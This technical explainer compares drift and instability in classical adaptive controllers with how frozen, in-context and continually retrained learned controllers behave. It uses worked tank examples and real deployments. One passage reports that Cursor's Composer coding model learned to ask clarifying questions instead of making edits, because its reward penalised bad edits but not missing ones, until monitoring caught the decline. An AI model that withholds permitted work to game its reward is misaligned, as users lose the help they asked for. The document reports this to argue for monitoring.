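# Which learned controllers adapt online, and where the comparison with adaptive control breaks down

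## How does a classical adaptive controller learn, and how does learning destabilise it?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run. The field's first problem was controlling aircraft, which respond differently to their control surfaces at different speeds and heights, so no single group of settings suits a whole flight. From the 1950s engineers built autopilots that retuned themselves in the air, at first with little theory to guide them. The lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) list the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967 among the disasters of the period. Researchers developed stability proofs in the 1970s, but within a few years they found that small departures from the proofs' assumptions could cause the adjustment itself to destabilise the system.

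Neural networks trained on data now control legged robots, drones and industrial machinery, and people who know adaptive control often expect learning to destabilise these networks too. Whether they are right depends on what, if anything, still changes in the network after training. The classical mechanism is simple enough to work out on paper, and a learned controller can then be checked for the same parts.

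### Feedback and loop gain

Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a motor, a furnace or an aircraft. A *disturbance* is an influence on the plant that does not come from the controller, such as wind, friction or a change of load. A controller with *feedback* measures what the plant does, compares it with what the plant should do and acts to reduce the difference. *Loop gain* is the strength of that response. Doubling it roughly halves how far a steady disturbance can displace the plant, which makes high gain attractive.

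Lag limits how much gain a controller can safely use. An actuator takes time to respond, so its correction to an oscillating error can arrive after the error has changed sign. At the frequency where the delay around the loop is half a cycle (a phase lag of 180 degrees), the correction adds to the swing it should oppose. If the loop gain at that frequency is above one, each swing is larger than the last. Åström (1987) concludes in *Adaptive Control* that, for controllers with fixed settings, high gain is safe only at frequencies where the designer knows the plant's phase to within 90 degrees. No such controller can stabilise an integrator (a plant that accumulates its input) whose sign is unknown, because the right action for one sign is wrong for the other. Adaptive controllers are meant for cases like this, where the designer knows too little to choose the gain beforehand.

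### Model-reference adaptive control

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) takes *model-reference adaptive control* as representative of the field. The designer specifies a *reference model*, a small simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. Plant and model receive the same command, and the difference between their states is the *tracking error*. The *adaptive law* is the rule by which the controller uses the measured error to change its own parameters, here its gains, while it runs.

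One state variable is enough to see the workings. Apart from notation, this is the version that Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analyse:

- plant: dx/dt = ax + u, where the designer does not know a
- reference model: dy/dt = −by + r, where r is the command and b is positive
- controller: u = −kx + r, where k is the adjustable gain
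- tracking error: e = x − y
- adaptive law: dk/dt = gxe, where g sets the speed of adaptation

The scheme assumes that an ideal gain K exists that would make the plant behave exactly like the model (the *matching assumption*). Here K = a + b. The controller cannot compute K because a is unknown, but the stability proof requires only that K exists.

That proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that works like energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. A suitable choice is

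V = e²/2 + (k − K)²/(2g).

Subtracting the model from the plant gives de/dt = −be − (k − K)x. This error equation contributes −be² − (k − K)xe to dV/dt, and the adaptive law contributes +(k − K)xe. The law is chosen so that the (k − K)xe terms cancel, leaving dV/dt = −be². V therefore never rises, so its starting value limits both the error and the gain for all time. Because V also cannot fall below zero, the total of be² over time is finite, and the tracking error tends to zero.

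The argument does not show that k converges to K. The controller finds a gain that works for the commands it has received, which may differ from the true gain. To guarantee convergence to the true gain, engineers require *persistent excitation*, meaning signals that vary enough to identify every parameter being estimated. As Vernade and colleagues point out, such signals conflict with holding a plant steady, and many adaptive controllers track well without them.

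In a simulation by Vernade and colleagues, a second-order system loses almost all its friction halfway through the run, when its damping coefficient drops from 10 to 0.1. The controller's gains change rapidly at that moment, and the output keeps following its reference.

However, the standard proofs for direct schemes (those that adjust the controller's gains without first estimating a model of the plant) require strict conditions, which Åström lists. The designer must know the sign of the plant's gain and its relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between input and output. The assumed model must be at least as complex as the real plant, a condition that almost no physical system meets. The plant must also have no unstable zeros, which rules out certain plants that first respond in the wrong direction. Åström also notes a paradox in the proofs, which rely on a phase lag that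 never exceeds 90 degrees. An engineer could control a plant with that property using a fixed high gain, without any adaptation.

A disturbance d invalidates the proof. It changes the rate of change of V to −be² + de, which is certain to be negative only when the error is larger than d/b. When the error is smaller than that, V may rise, and any lasting growth has to be in the gain because the error is small.

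### An integrator with a slow actuator

In one example, a pump controls the level in a tank that has a steady, unmeasured inflow. The level is an integrator with a constant disturbance, dx/dt = u + d, where x is the level relative to its target, u is the pump's action and d is the inflow. The controller is u = −kx. The command and the reference model both stay at zero, so the tracking error is x and the adaptive law becomes dk/dt = gx². Åström describes the same accumulating law in R. D. Nussbaum's "universal stabiliser" of 1983, a controller designed for a plant of unknown sign.

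Without the inflow, k² + gx² stays constant, so the gain rises as the level returns to its target, then levels off at a finite value. Starting from x = 1 and k = 1, with g = 1, it levels off at about 1.41.

With the inflow the level never quite returns. Once the first transient has passed, the pump must cancel the disturbance, which requires kx = d, so the level sits at x = d/k. Putting this into the adaptive law gives dk/dt = gd²/k², and integrating gives

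k³ = k(0)³ + 3gd²t.

The gain therefore grows without bound, as the cube root of time, while the error d/k keeps shrinking. This is *parameter drift*, in which a disturbance or a model error keeps an adjusted parameter moving slowly, and the movement carries no useful information. The law raises the gain whatever causes the error, and here no finite gain can remove the cause.

In the ideal plant this would be harmless, because an integrator under proportional feedback is stable at any positive gain. A real pump, however, responds with some lag. Suppose it behaves like two lags of m seconds in series, 1/(ms+1)², and the designer's model omits them. Such omitted plant behaviour is called *unmodelled dynamics*. At a frequency of 1/m radians per second, each lag adds 45 degrees of phase lag and the integrator adds 90, for a total of 180. At that frequency the two lags together halve the signal's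 amplitude and the integrator multiplies it by m, so the loop gain is km/2. The loop is stable only while this is below one, that is, for k below 2/m.

If g = d = 1 and m = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the drifting gain reaches it when 3t = 8,000, after about 2,670 seconds. The gain passes 10, half the limit, after 333 seconds. Over the next 39 minutes, the drift lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.05 and uses up the rest of the stability margin. An operator who watched only the error would see steady improvement until the level began to oscillate about 1.6 times a second. The oscillation would enlarge x², which would drive the gain up faster.

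An engineer would normally add an integral term, which removes the steady error caused by a constant inflow. But an irregular inflow would still leave an error whose square never averages to zero.

The field's answer was to change the adaptive law. Many of the changes, as *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts, began as protection against unmodelled dynamics; their use in neural networks came with complications of its own. The main ones are these:

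- *Leakage* adds a term that pulls the parameter back towards a fixed value, here dk/dt = gx² − ck.
- *Projection* keeps the parameter inside a set that the designer chose in advance.
- A *dead zone* switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold.
- *Normalisation* divides the update by a measure of signal size, so that large signals do not cause violent adjustments.

With leakage, the gain settles at k³ = gd²/c, where adaptation raises it as fast as leakage lowers it. The table shows the outcome for several tank settings, all with g = 1 and m = 0.1.

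| Adaptive law | Disturbance | Where the gain goes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | none | stops at 1.41 | error vanishes |
| plain | 1 | passes 20 after about 2,670 s | unstable |
| leakage, c = 0.001 | 1 | settles at 10 | steady error of 0.1 |
| leakage, c = 0.0001 | 1 | heads for 21.5, passes 20 after about 5,360 s | unstable |
| dead zone, threshold 0.1 | 1 | stops at 10 | steady error of 0.1 |
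| projection, ceiling 15 | 1 | stops at 15 | steady error of 0.067 |

Normalisation would change almost nothing here, because the error is small throughout. Leakage that is too weak only doubles the time to failure. The stronger leakage works while the disturbance stays below about 2.8, and the dead zone works while it stays below 2. The ceiling of 15 works for any constant disturbance, but fails if the pump's lags are longer than 0.13 seconds each. So the designer still has to know a bound on the disturbance in advance to use leakage or a dead zone, and a bound on the lags to use a ceiling.

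### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed the same thing happening in the leading algorithms of their day. In their example, the designer assumes the plant is 2/(s+1), a single lag of one second. The real plant has a further factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a well-damped response about fifteen times faster, which most engineers would ignore. The reference model is 3/(s+3). The controller adjusts two gains, one on the plant's output and one on the command, and starts with a feedback gain of 0.65. The conditions in Hussain and colleagues imply that the loop would be stable at fixed feedback gains up to about 17.

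| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | output and gains grow, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, feedback gain drifts, then instability |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | long quiet spell with a steady error, then instability |

The frequency of 16.1 radians per second matters because the controlled plant's phase lag there is 180 degrees. The adaptation therefore reinforces the oscillation that drives it, and the system fails while its gains are still well inside the region that is stable under a linear analysis. At 8 radians per second the lag is 133 degrees, so the system cannot fail this way. Runs with a disturbance at that frequency, or with a constant one, fail by drift instead, as the tank does.

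Rohrs and colleagues trace both routes to instability to the way the algorithms multiply the error by a measured signal, integrate the product and multiply again. When the error and the signal share a frequency, their product generally has a constant part, whose integral grows for as long as the run lasts. A bounded error can therefore produce an unbounded gain. They also found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left at the output. Halving the inflow to the tank therefore delays failure by a factor of four but does not prevent it.

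From this they concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Rohrs (1982) had argued in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, that the fault seemed common to all adaptive algorithms. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify the whole field.

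The first reply, Åström's *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983), came at once. Two of the four critics, Rohrs and Stein, soon changed their emphasis and wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) with Åström. The most direct answer came much later, when Hussain and colleagues took the plant, the unmodelled factor and the destabilising command from the counterexample, adjusted only the feedback gain, and added projection with a ceiling of 16.7. Their law leaves the update unchanged until the gain nears the ceiling, then scales down any outward movement, reaching zero at the ceiling. In simulation the gain drifted for 1,377.5 seconds, then settled close to the ceiling and stayed there with every signal bounded. Without the ceiling, the system went unstable. They also proved boundedness for any bounded command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics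 that includes the one in the counterexample.

Boundedness does not guarantee good performance, and with a constant command of 10 the same controller fell into a permanent cycle. Setting the ceiling also requires knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits. The original paper was right about the mechanism, but its verdict was explicitly on algorithms that did not yet have a working protection. The verdict did not hold up as a judgement on adaptive control in general. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, a survey of industrial practice, reports adaptive systems that had run for over ten years and more than 4,000 adaptive dialysis machines in service. The survey adds that automatic tuning is often enough without continuous adaptation, so part of the commercial success comes from controllers that tune themselves on request and then keep their settings fixed.

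More recent guarantees also hold only up to a threshold. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants if the unmodelled part is a small enough fraction of the size of the states and inputs. If the model is a neural network, a larger network can reduce the unmodelled part, but it can also lower the threshold below which the proof holds.

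### Bursting and slow drift

Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984), in *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, distinguish five types of instability, one of which is parameter drift. Some systems also show *bursting*, in which large oscillations break out after a long quiet period, die down by themselves, and later return.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* demonstrates bursting in about the smallest system that can have it. The plant follows x(t+1) = px(t) + c + u(t). The controller estimates p and uses the estimate to bring x to a set point r, but its model omits the constant c. At equilibrium x equals r exactly, while the estimate of p is wrong by c/r because it has absorbed the effect of the constant. With the estimate held at that value, any small deviation from the set point is multiplied by −c/r at each step, so it changes sign every time and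 fades slowly if c is only a little less than r. With r = 1 and the adaptation settings from Åström's slides, the equilibrium is stable at c = 0.9 and loses its stability at about c = 0.95.

Past that point the alternation grows until the output swings widely. The swings give the estimator the varied data it lacked, so the estimate moves back towards the true p and the output settles. Then the data become uninformative again, the estimate drifts back to its wrong value, and the cycle repeats. The tank's gain cannot recover this way, because x² is never negative and the gain can only rise. Åström shows that noise can also produce bursts, when sensor noise passes through the adaptive law into the gains, making the loop's coefficients random.

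Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that the parameters can drift into instability even when the signals are persistently exciting and the adaptation gain is arbitrarily small. Stability then depends on the frequencies at which the signal has its energy. The adaptive law moves the parameters in the right direction on average at frequencies where the relevant part of the loop lags by less than 90 degrees, and in the wrong direction where the lag is between 90 and 270 degrees. Slow adaptation is stable if the signal has more energy at the first set of frequencies than at the second, with each frequency weighted by how strongly the loop responds there.

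In an example from Åström, an adaptive law has to find a feedforward gain (a gain applied to the command, with no feedback from the plant) for a plant with one neglected fast lag. The correct gain is 1. The plant's phase lag passes 90 degrees at 4 radians per second. With a sinusoidal command at 3.9 radians per second, the law settles on a gain of 21.5, and at 4.1 it diverges. A second law, which multiplies the error by the reference model's output instead of the raw command, settles at 1.06 at both frequencies. Kokotovic and colleagues likewise recommend filtering out the harmful frequencies. Lowering the adaptation speed only delays the first law's divergence or its convergence to the wrong gain.

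### The ingredients of drift

The drift that destroyed the tank's controller, and that Rohrs and colleagues saw under disturbances, needs four things together.

1. **A parameter that accumulates.** The controller must carry a quantity from one moment to the next and add to it, as k adds up gx². A gain that the controller recomputed from scratch at each instant could be wrong but could not drift.
2. **An update driven by error that never vanishes.** A disturbance, noise or a mismatch between plant and model has to keep the adaptive law supplied. In the tank without an inflow the error died out and the gain stopped at 1.41.
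3. **No restoring force.** Nothing pulls the parameter back or stops it short of danger. Leakage supplies such a pull, and a ceiling or a dead zone supplies a stop, if the designer has set them well.
4. **A path from the parameter to loop gain.** The drifting quantity must change how strongly the controller answers an error. A drifting constant added to the pump's command would move the level away from its target, but it would leave the stability limit of 20 and the distance to it untouched.

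## Which learned controllers change while they run?

A learned controller chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule learned from data rather than derived from an engineer's equations. The policy is usually a neural network. Training repeatedly makes small corrections to the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, and weights that accumulate corrections can drift. In many learned controllers, however, training ends before the controller starts work, and the weights stay fixed from then on.

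Whether drift is possible depends on the controller's *adaptation state*, meaning whatever persists and changes during operation and alters how the controller maps observations to actions. Learned controllers divide into three kinds according to what that state contains:

- A *frozen policy* has no adaptation state. Its weights are fixed, and it carries no memory that would let it adapt.
- An *in-context adapter* also has fixed weights, but it keeps a memory of recent observations and actions, and its behaviour changes with the contents. The walking controllers Rapid Motor Adaptation and LocoFormer are examples.
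- A *continual learner* goes on updating its weights from data gathered in operation.

For the tank in the previous section, a frozen policy would be a network that turns the current level into a pump command. An in-context adapter would read the last minute of levels and commands, which contain evidence of the pump's lag, and could respond more gently when the pump is slow. A continual learner would adjust its weights while running, as the adaptive law adjusted the gain k.

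### Feedback without adaptation

All three kinds react to what they measure, and people often call that reaction adaptation. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. On the real machine, the network commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In one experiment, the operators heated the plasma with a particle beam, which changed its properties considerably, and the controller kept the plasma's current and shape close to their targets. The paper concludes that the controller "can robustly adapt to a changing plasma state".

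The controller did not adapt by the definition above. The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current measurements and targets, and the team did not tune its weights after training. A larger network with a memory, the *critic*, estimated long-run reward during training but was not used in the experiments. Changes in the plasma changed the measurements and therefore the voltages, but the rule connecting them stayed the same.

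With a fixed gain, the tank's level settles at x = d/k, so doubling the inflow doubles the error, regardless of past inflow. Under the adaptive law, the gain depends on past errors. Once the gain has moved far from its starting value, the error is close to the cube root of d/(3gt). A tank that has always had twice the inflow then has an error only 26% larger, because its gain has risen further. Two such tanks at the same level would receive different pump commands because their histories differ.

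An integral term, the usual way to remove a steady error, is harder to classify. It keeps a running total of past error and adds a multiple of it to the pump's command, so the same level can produce different commands on different days. The definition of adaptation state, read strictly, includes that total. Engineers still treat integral action as ordinary feedback because the coefficients that determine whether the loop is stable never change. A stored quantity matters for drift only if it can change the loop gain, as the tank's k can.

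### Three tests for a real system

Product descriptions use "adaptive" and "online" loosely. Three questions about the machinery give a more reliable answer:

1. **What does the system store between steps?** Candidates include weights that a training process still writes to, the internal state of a recurrent network (one that feeds part of its output back to itself), buffers of past inputs, filters and running averages.
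2. **What signal changes it?** A tracking error, a reward or a user's click can push a stored quantity in one direction for a long time. In a fixed-length buffer, each new observation simply displaces the oldest one.
3. **What resets it?** The end of an episode, a restart, an expiry date or an operator may clear the store. Sometimes nothing does.

In the adaptive tank, the stored quantity is the gain k. The squared error changes it, and nothing resets it. Having an operator return k to 1 every half hour would be enough to prevent the failure, because k would never exceed about 17.5 and the limit is 20, but the error would jump after every reset.

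The tests are most useful on systems that store several things at once. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, an autonomous drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy is a small network without internal memory, but three other things persist in flight:

- The network receives its own previous action as an input. Each new action replaces the last.
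- A Kalman filter, which blends a running estimate with new measurements, stores six numbers that describe the error in the drone's estimated position and how fast that error is growing. Sightings of the racing gates change these numbers, which start at zero.
- The standard flight controller that carries out the network's commands has an integral term, which resets when the throttle is cut.

Swift combines a frozen policy with conventional feedback. The filter corrects the position estimate that the network receives, and the integral term trims the motors, but neither changes the policy. If a propeller chipped during a race, the network would still give the same command for the same inputs.

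### Cases on the border

In some controllers, such as the drone controller Neural-Fly, a pretrained network computes features from the system's state. An adaptive law then adjusts a few coefficients that multiply those features. Almost all the parameters are fixed, but the coefficients accumulate updates in response to error and can alter the loop gain. Such a controller is therefore a continual learner, and the classical analysis applies to it almost unchanged.

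*Test-time training* is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the weights are reset between episodes. The network takes gradient steps on the inputs it meets after deployment, usually on a task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing a hidden part of the input. If the designer restores the original weights after each episode, the temporary changes work like a memory and the network resembles an in-context adapter. If the changes carry over to the next episode, the network is a continual learner.

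Other controllers learn on the robot for a few minutes and then stop. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) fitted human shoes to a four-legged Unitree Go2 whose walking policy had trained barefoot in simulation. They froze the policy's roughly 190,000 weights and added small modules, with 5,560 trainable parameters, that rescale its internal signals and adjust its output. The modules had no effect at first, and reinforcement learning then adjusted them over 30,000 control steps, about ten minutes of walking. Commanded to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second, the robot in shoes reached 0.10 before this training and 0.25 after it. The original policy reached only 0.15 without shoes, so the training also corrected errors left over from the simulator.

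During those ten minutes the robot was a continual learner, but its designers limited how far its controller could change. The modules could scale an internal signal only to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value, much as projection keeps a gain within bounds in adaptive control. In a single test without the limit, the robot learned to avoid falling but tracked its commands about as poorly as with no adaptation. After the 30,000 steps, the policy is frozen again, and a different pair of shoes gets its own set of modules.

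In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues froze the policy's weights and adjusted only a *latent vector*, a list of numbers that the policy takes as an extra input and that represents the physical properties of the robot and its surroundings. A small humanoid walked on a treadmill while a robot arm supported it with elastic ropes, and the treadmill's speed supplied the reward. Twenty minutes of training doubled the humanoid's walking speed. Reward-driven training updates the latent vector exactly as it would update a weight, so for those twenty minutes the robot is closer to a continual learner than to an in-context adapter, even though the vector looks like a memory.

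Swift's designers fine-tuned its network off the drone. They recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to correct the simulator, continued training in the simulator, and put the finished network back on the drone. A second round of this made almost no difference.

Stopping adaptation limits how long drift can continue. If an engineer froze the adaptive tank's gain after ten minutes, it would stay at 12.2, and the loop would remain stable for as long as the pump stayed the same, but the controller could no longer adjust to later changes.

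### Scheduled retraining as a slow loop

Many companies run a fixed network, collect data from it, train a new version and replace the old one, often after a release check. Each version stays fixed while it runs, but its behaviour affects the data used to train the next one, so the series of releases forms a feedback loop that updates once per retraining.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop in trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. Every five minutes, the system considered about 100,000 possible settings for a building's cooling plant, discarded those that its networks predicted would break an operating limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it chose a setting with a less certain prediction to gather informative data. The team retrained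 the networks each day on all the data collected so far, so the networks were fixed for 288 decisions at a time. The paper calls this "a form of policy iteration directly on the real system". Policy iteration is the standard reinforcement learning procedure of repeatedly evaluating and improving the current policy.

A longer interval between updates slows drift but does not remove its cause. Suppose engineers run the tank's pump at a fixed gain each day and raise the gain every night by ten times that day's mean squared error. With an inflow of 1 and a starting gain of 10, the first night adds 0.1 and later nights add less. The cube of the gain grows by about 30 a night, so the gain passes the stability limit of 20 after about 233 nights.

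As in the continuously adapting tank, the error keeps falling until the loop becomes unstable, so every release up to that point would pass a check that compared only average errors. Engineers who also disturbed the level and timed how long the oscillation took to die away would see the stability margin shrinking months earlier. Scheduled retraining leaves time for this test, unlike an adaptive law that runs at every instant.

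Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a loop of this kind to update Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A full cycle takes about five hours.

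At one stage Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones. Its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. This differed from the tank's parameter drift because the updates followed a faulty reward. It shows that a sequence of frozen models can move steadily in a bad direction, so people have to monitor the sequence as well as test each release.

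### What deployed systems do

The table classifies systems based on how their makers described them. Some of the systems were trials, and the intervals are the ones in use at the time of those descriptions.

| System | What changes in operation | How often | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak magnet control | no weights | never | frozen policy |
| Swift racing drone | no weights | never | frozen policy |
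| Cooling of two commercial buildings | prediction networks | daily | continual learner |
| Cooling of Google's data centres | not established | not established | unclear |
| Fugu, video streaming | prediction networks | daily | continual learner |
| Monolith, recommendations | user and item parameters; shared network weights | about every minute; daily | continual learner |
| Cursor Tab, code completion | model weights | every 1.5 to 2 hours | continual learner |
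| Cursor Composer, coding agent | all weights | about every 5 hours | continual learner |

Data-centre cooling is a popular example of a controller that learns while it runs, but there is little public evidence for this. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, but that does not establish whether Google retrains its own version, or how often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) will not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that it is more than predictive control. The survey does count the two building trials, but as field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. The learned controller alternated daily with Trane's conventional one for about three months at each site, and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

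Recommendation systems update much faster. They are controllers in a loose sense, since they choose what to show, observe the response and choose again. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes ByteDance's system, which continues training on users' actions after deployment. It holds a separate group of parameters for each user and each item, and sends the recently changed ones to the live service about once a minute. The network weights that all users share change more slowly and are sent once a day. Parameters expire when their user or item has been inactive for a set period. After a server failure, the affected part of the model returns to a snapshot up to a day old, and the team found that this caused almost no loss of quality.

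More frequent updates improve predictions. On a public set of advertising data, online training raised a standard measure of ranking accuracy from 79.43 to 79.80 with updates every half hour, and from 79.42 to 79.66 with updates every five hours. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the reported improvement was far larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Tests that last a week or less provide little evidence about slow drift. They also measure how well the model predicts clicks and don't show how the loop changes what users click on over months.

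Cursor's Tab, a code-completion model that suggests a programmer's next edit, has to be trained in a closed loop with its users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p exceeds 0.25. The training method requires suggestions made by the current model, so after each update Cursor can't reuse the old data and has to release the new model to users to collect more. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

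### Daily retraining against an old model

Frequent updates are not always worthwhile. The best long-run evidence comes from Puffer, a free television-streaming site that randomly assigns viewers to different control algorithms. Puffer divides video into chunks of about two seconds and stores each chunk at several quality levels. The controller picks which version of the next chunk to send. A larger file gives a better picture, but playback stalls if it arrives too late.

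In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) built Fugu, a controller for this site. Its neural networks predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm uses the predictions to choose. Fugu changes on two time scales. Within a stream, the networks read the sizes and arrival times of the last eight chunks, a memory of about 16 seconds, with each new chunk replacing the oldest. The team also retrained the networks every day on the previous two weeks of data, starting from the previous day's weights.

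To test whether daily retraining helped, Yan and colleagues compared the current version in August 2019 with versions last trained in February, March, April and May. They could not detect a significant difference, and concluded that daily retraining "appears to be overkill". This first comparison was weak evidence on its own, because each version served only 106 to 131 days' worth of video, and they calculated that even a year's worth would not reliably reveal a 20% difference in stalling. They continued the comparison until January 2020 and still found no benefit from daily retraining. By then the comparison covered 10.7 years of video, and the oldest version was up to 11 months out of date.

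Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024), in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, followed the comparison between the retrained model and the old one over almost 900 days. On average, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced the time spent stalled by 4.17%. The results varied widely, and the retrained model stalled half as much as the old one in some months and twice as much in others. They blame the random choice of training data. Most viewing sessions are alike, so a random sample contains few of the rare conditions that cause stalls.

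Memento keeps the more unusual data and retrains only when the stored data has changed enough to offer something new. Over nine months on Puffer, it retrained seven times. Its video stalled 14% less than that of the model that was never retrained, but picture quality was 0.13% lower. How often a controller updates is therefore a poor guide to how well it keeps up with its surroundings.

The origin of the training data mattered much more than its age. Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator that replayed recorded network speeds. That version performed far worse on the live site than every other algorithm they tested, while versions trained on real Puffer traffic still worked well months later with their weights unchanged.

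## How does a frozen policy fail if nothing in it can drift?

Parameter drift and bursting both require parameters that change during operation, and a frozen policy's weights do not. Even a tracking error that persists for years cannot cause the adaptive tank's slow climb towards instability. Of the four ingredients of drift, a frozen policy always keeps the path from parameters to loop gain, because its weights still determine how strongly it responds to an error. That response can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the plant changes.

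### The plant moves and the gain does not

Suppose an engineer freezes the tank controller's gain at 10. The stability limit is 2/m, where m is the pump's lag in seconds. A new pump has a lag of 0.1 seconds, so the limit is 20, twice the frozen gain. As wear slows the pump, the limit falls to 10 when m reaches 0.2 and to 8 when m reaches 0.25. The table gives the behaviour at a gain of 10 and an inflow of 1, and its last column describes the oscillation after a small disturbance to the level.

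| Pump lag m (seconds) | Highest stable gain | Steady error | Oscillation after a knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.1 | halves every 0.6 s |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | 0.1 | halves every 1.9 s |
| 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.1 | halves every 13 s |
| 0.25 | 8 | never settles | doubles every 3.7 s |

The steady error is d/k, which does not depend on the lag, so it stays at 0.1 until the loop becomes unstable. In the adaptive tank, by contrast, the error fell as the loop approached instability. Timing the decay after a knock reveals the approaching instability in both tanks.

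Resetting the adaptive tank's gain to 1 makes its loop safe again, but restarting the frozen controller does not help because it has no stored quantity to clear. The plain adaptive law would not help with the worn pump either, since it can only raise the gain and the pump needs a lower one.

### A different gain at every operating point

The tank's controller has one gain because its command is a fixed multiple of the level. A neural network's command is a curved function of its inputs, so its gain for small errors is the slope of that curve at the current operating point. With several inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a matrix, the *Jacobian*, whose entries give the change in each command per small change in each measurement.

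Suppose training produced the policy u = −(10x + 5x³) for the tank with the new pump. Its local gain at level x is 10 + 15x². With an inflow of 1, the level settles near 0.1, where the local gain is about 10.2, so an engineer would measure a comfortable margin below the limit of 20. With an inflow of 15, the level settles at 1, where the local gain is 25 and the loop is unstable. The loop becomes unstable at an inflow of about 10.9, although neither the pump nor the policy has changed.

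Aircraft designers face the same difficulty. A nonlinear system can pass every stability check on its linearised model and still be unstable at some flight condition, as *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) points out. The risk is greater in hypersonic flight, where the aerodynamics can be more strongly nonlinear.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce policies with steep slopes. It explores by adding random noise to the commands, and *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) attributes jittery motion to policies that fit the high-frequency signals in this noise. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) identifies another cause, errors in the estimated value of actions, which push the policy towards extreme commands. Such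 a policy makes a real robot with noisy sensors shake and can damage it.

Limiting the slope equally in all states would also remove sharp responses that some tasks need. Kobayashi and Yamanaka therefore penalise differences in behaviour only between neighbouring states along the robot's path. A four-legged robot trained this way walked more smoothly, used less energy and coped better with sudden changes in its commanded speed. The penalty applies to states that occur in training, so it doesn't guarantee a limited slope elsewhere.

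### Shifts that the controller causes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in operation. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five places where it can occur: the starting state, the plant's dynamics, the observations, the reward, and the way the hardware carries out the policy, for example by rounding its outputs. A worn pump changes the dynamics, and a miscalibrated level sensor changes the observations.

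A controller can also cause a shift through its own actions. The clearest case is *imitation learning*, in which engineers record an expert at work and train a network to reproduce the expert's actions. The recordings contain only the states the expert reached. A small mistake takes the network to a slightly different state, where it had fewer training examples and makes a larger mistake, which takes it further from the expert's states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding error.

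An imitator's errors can compound even on a stable plant, where disturbances die away. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for some plants that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. On these plants, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

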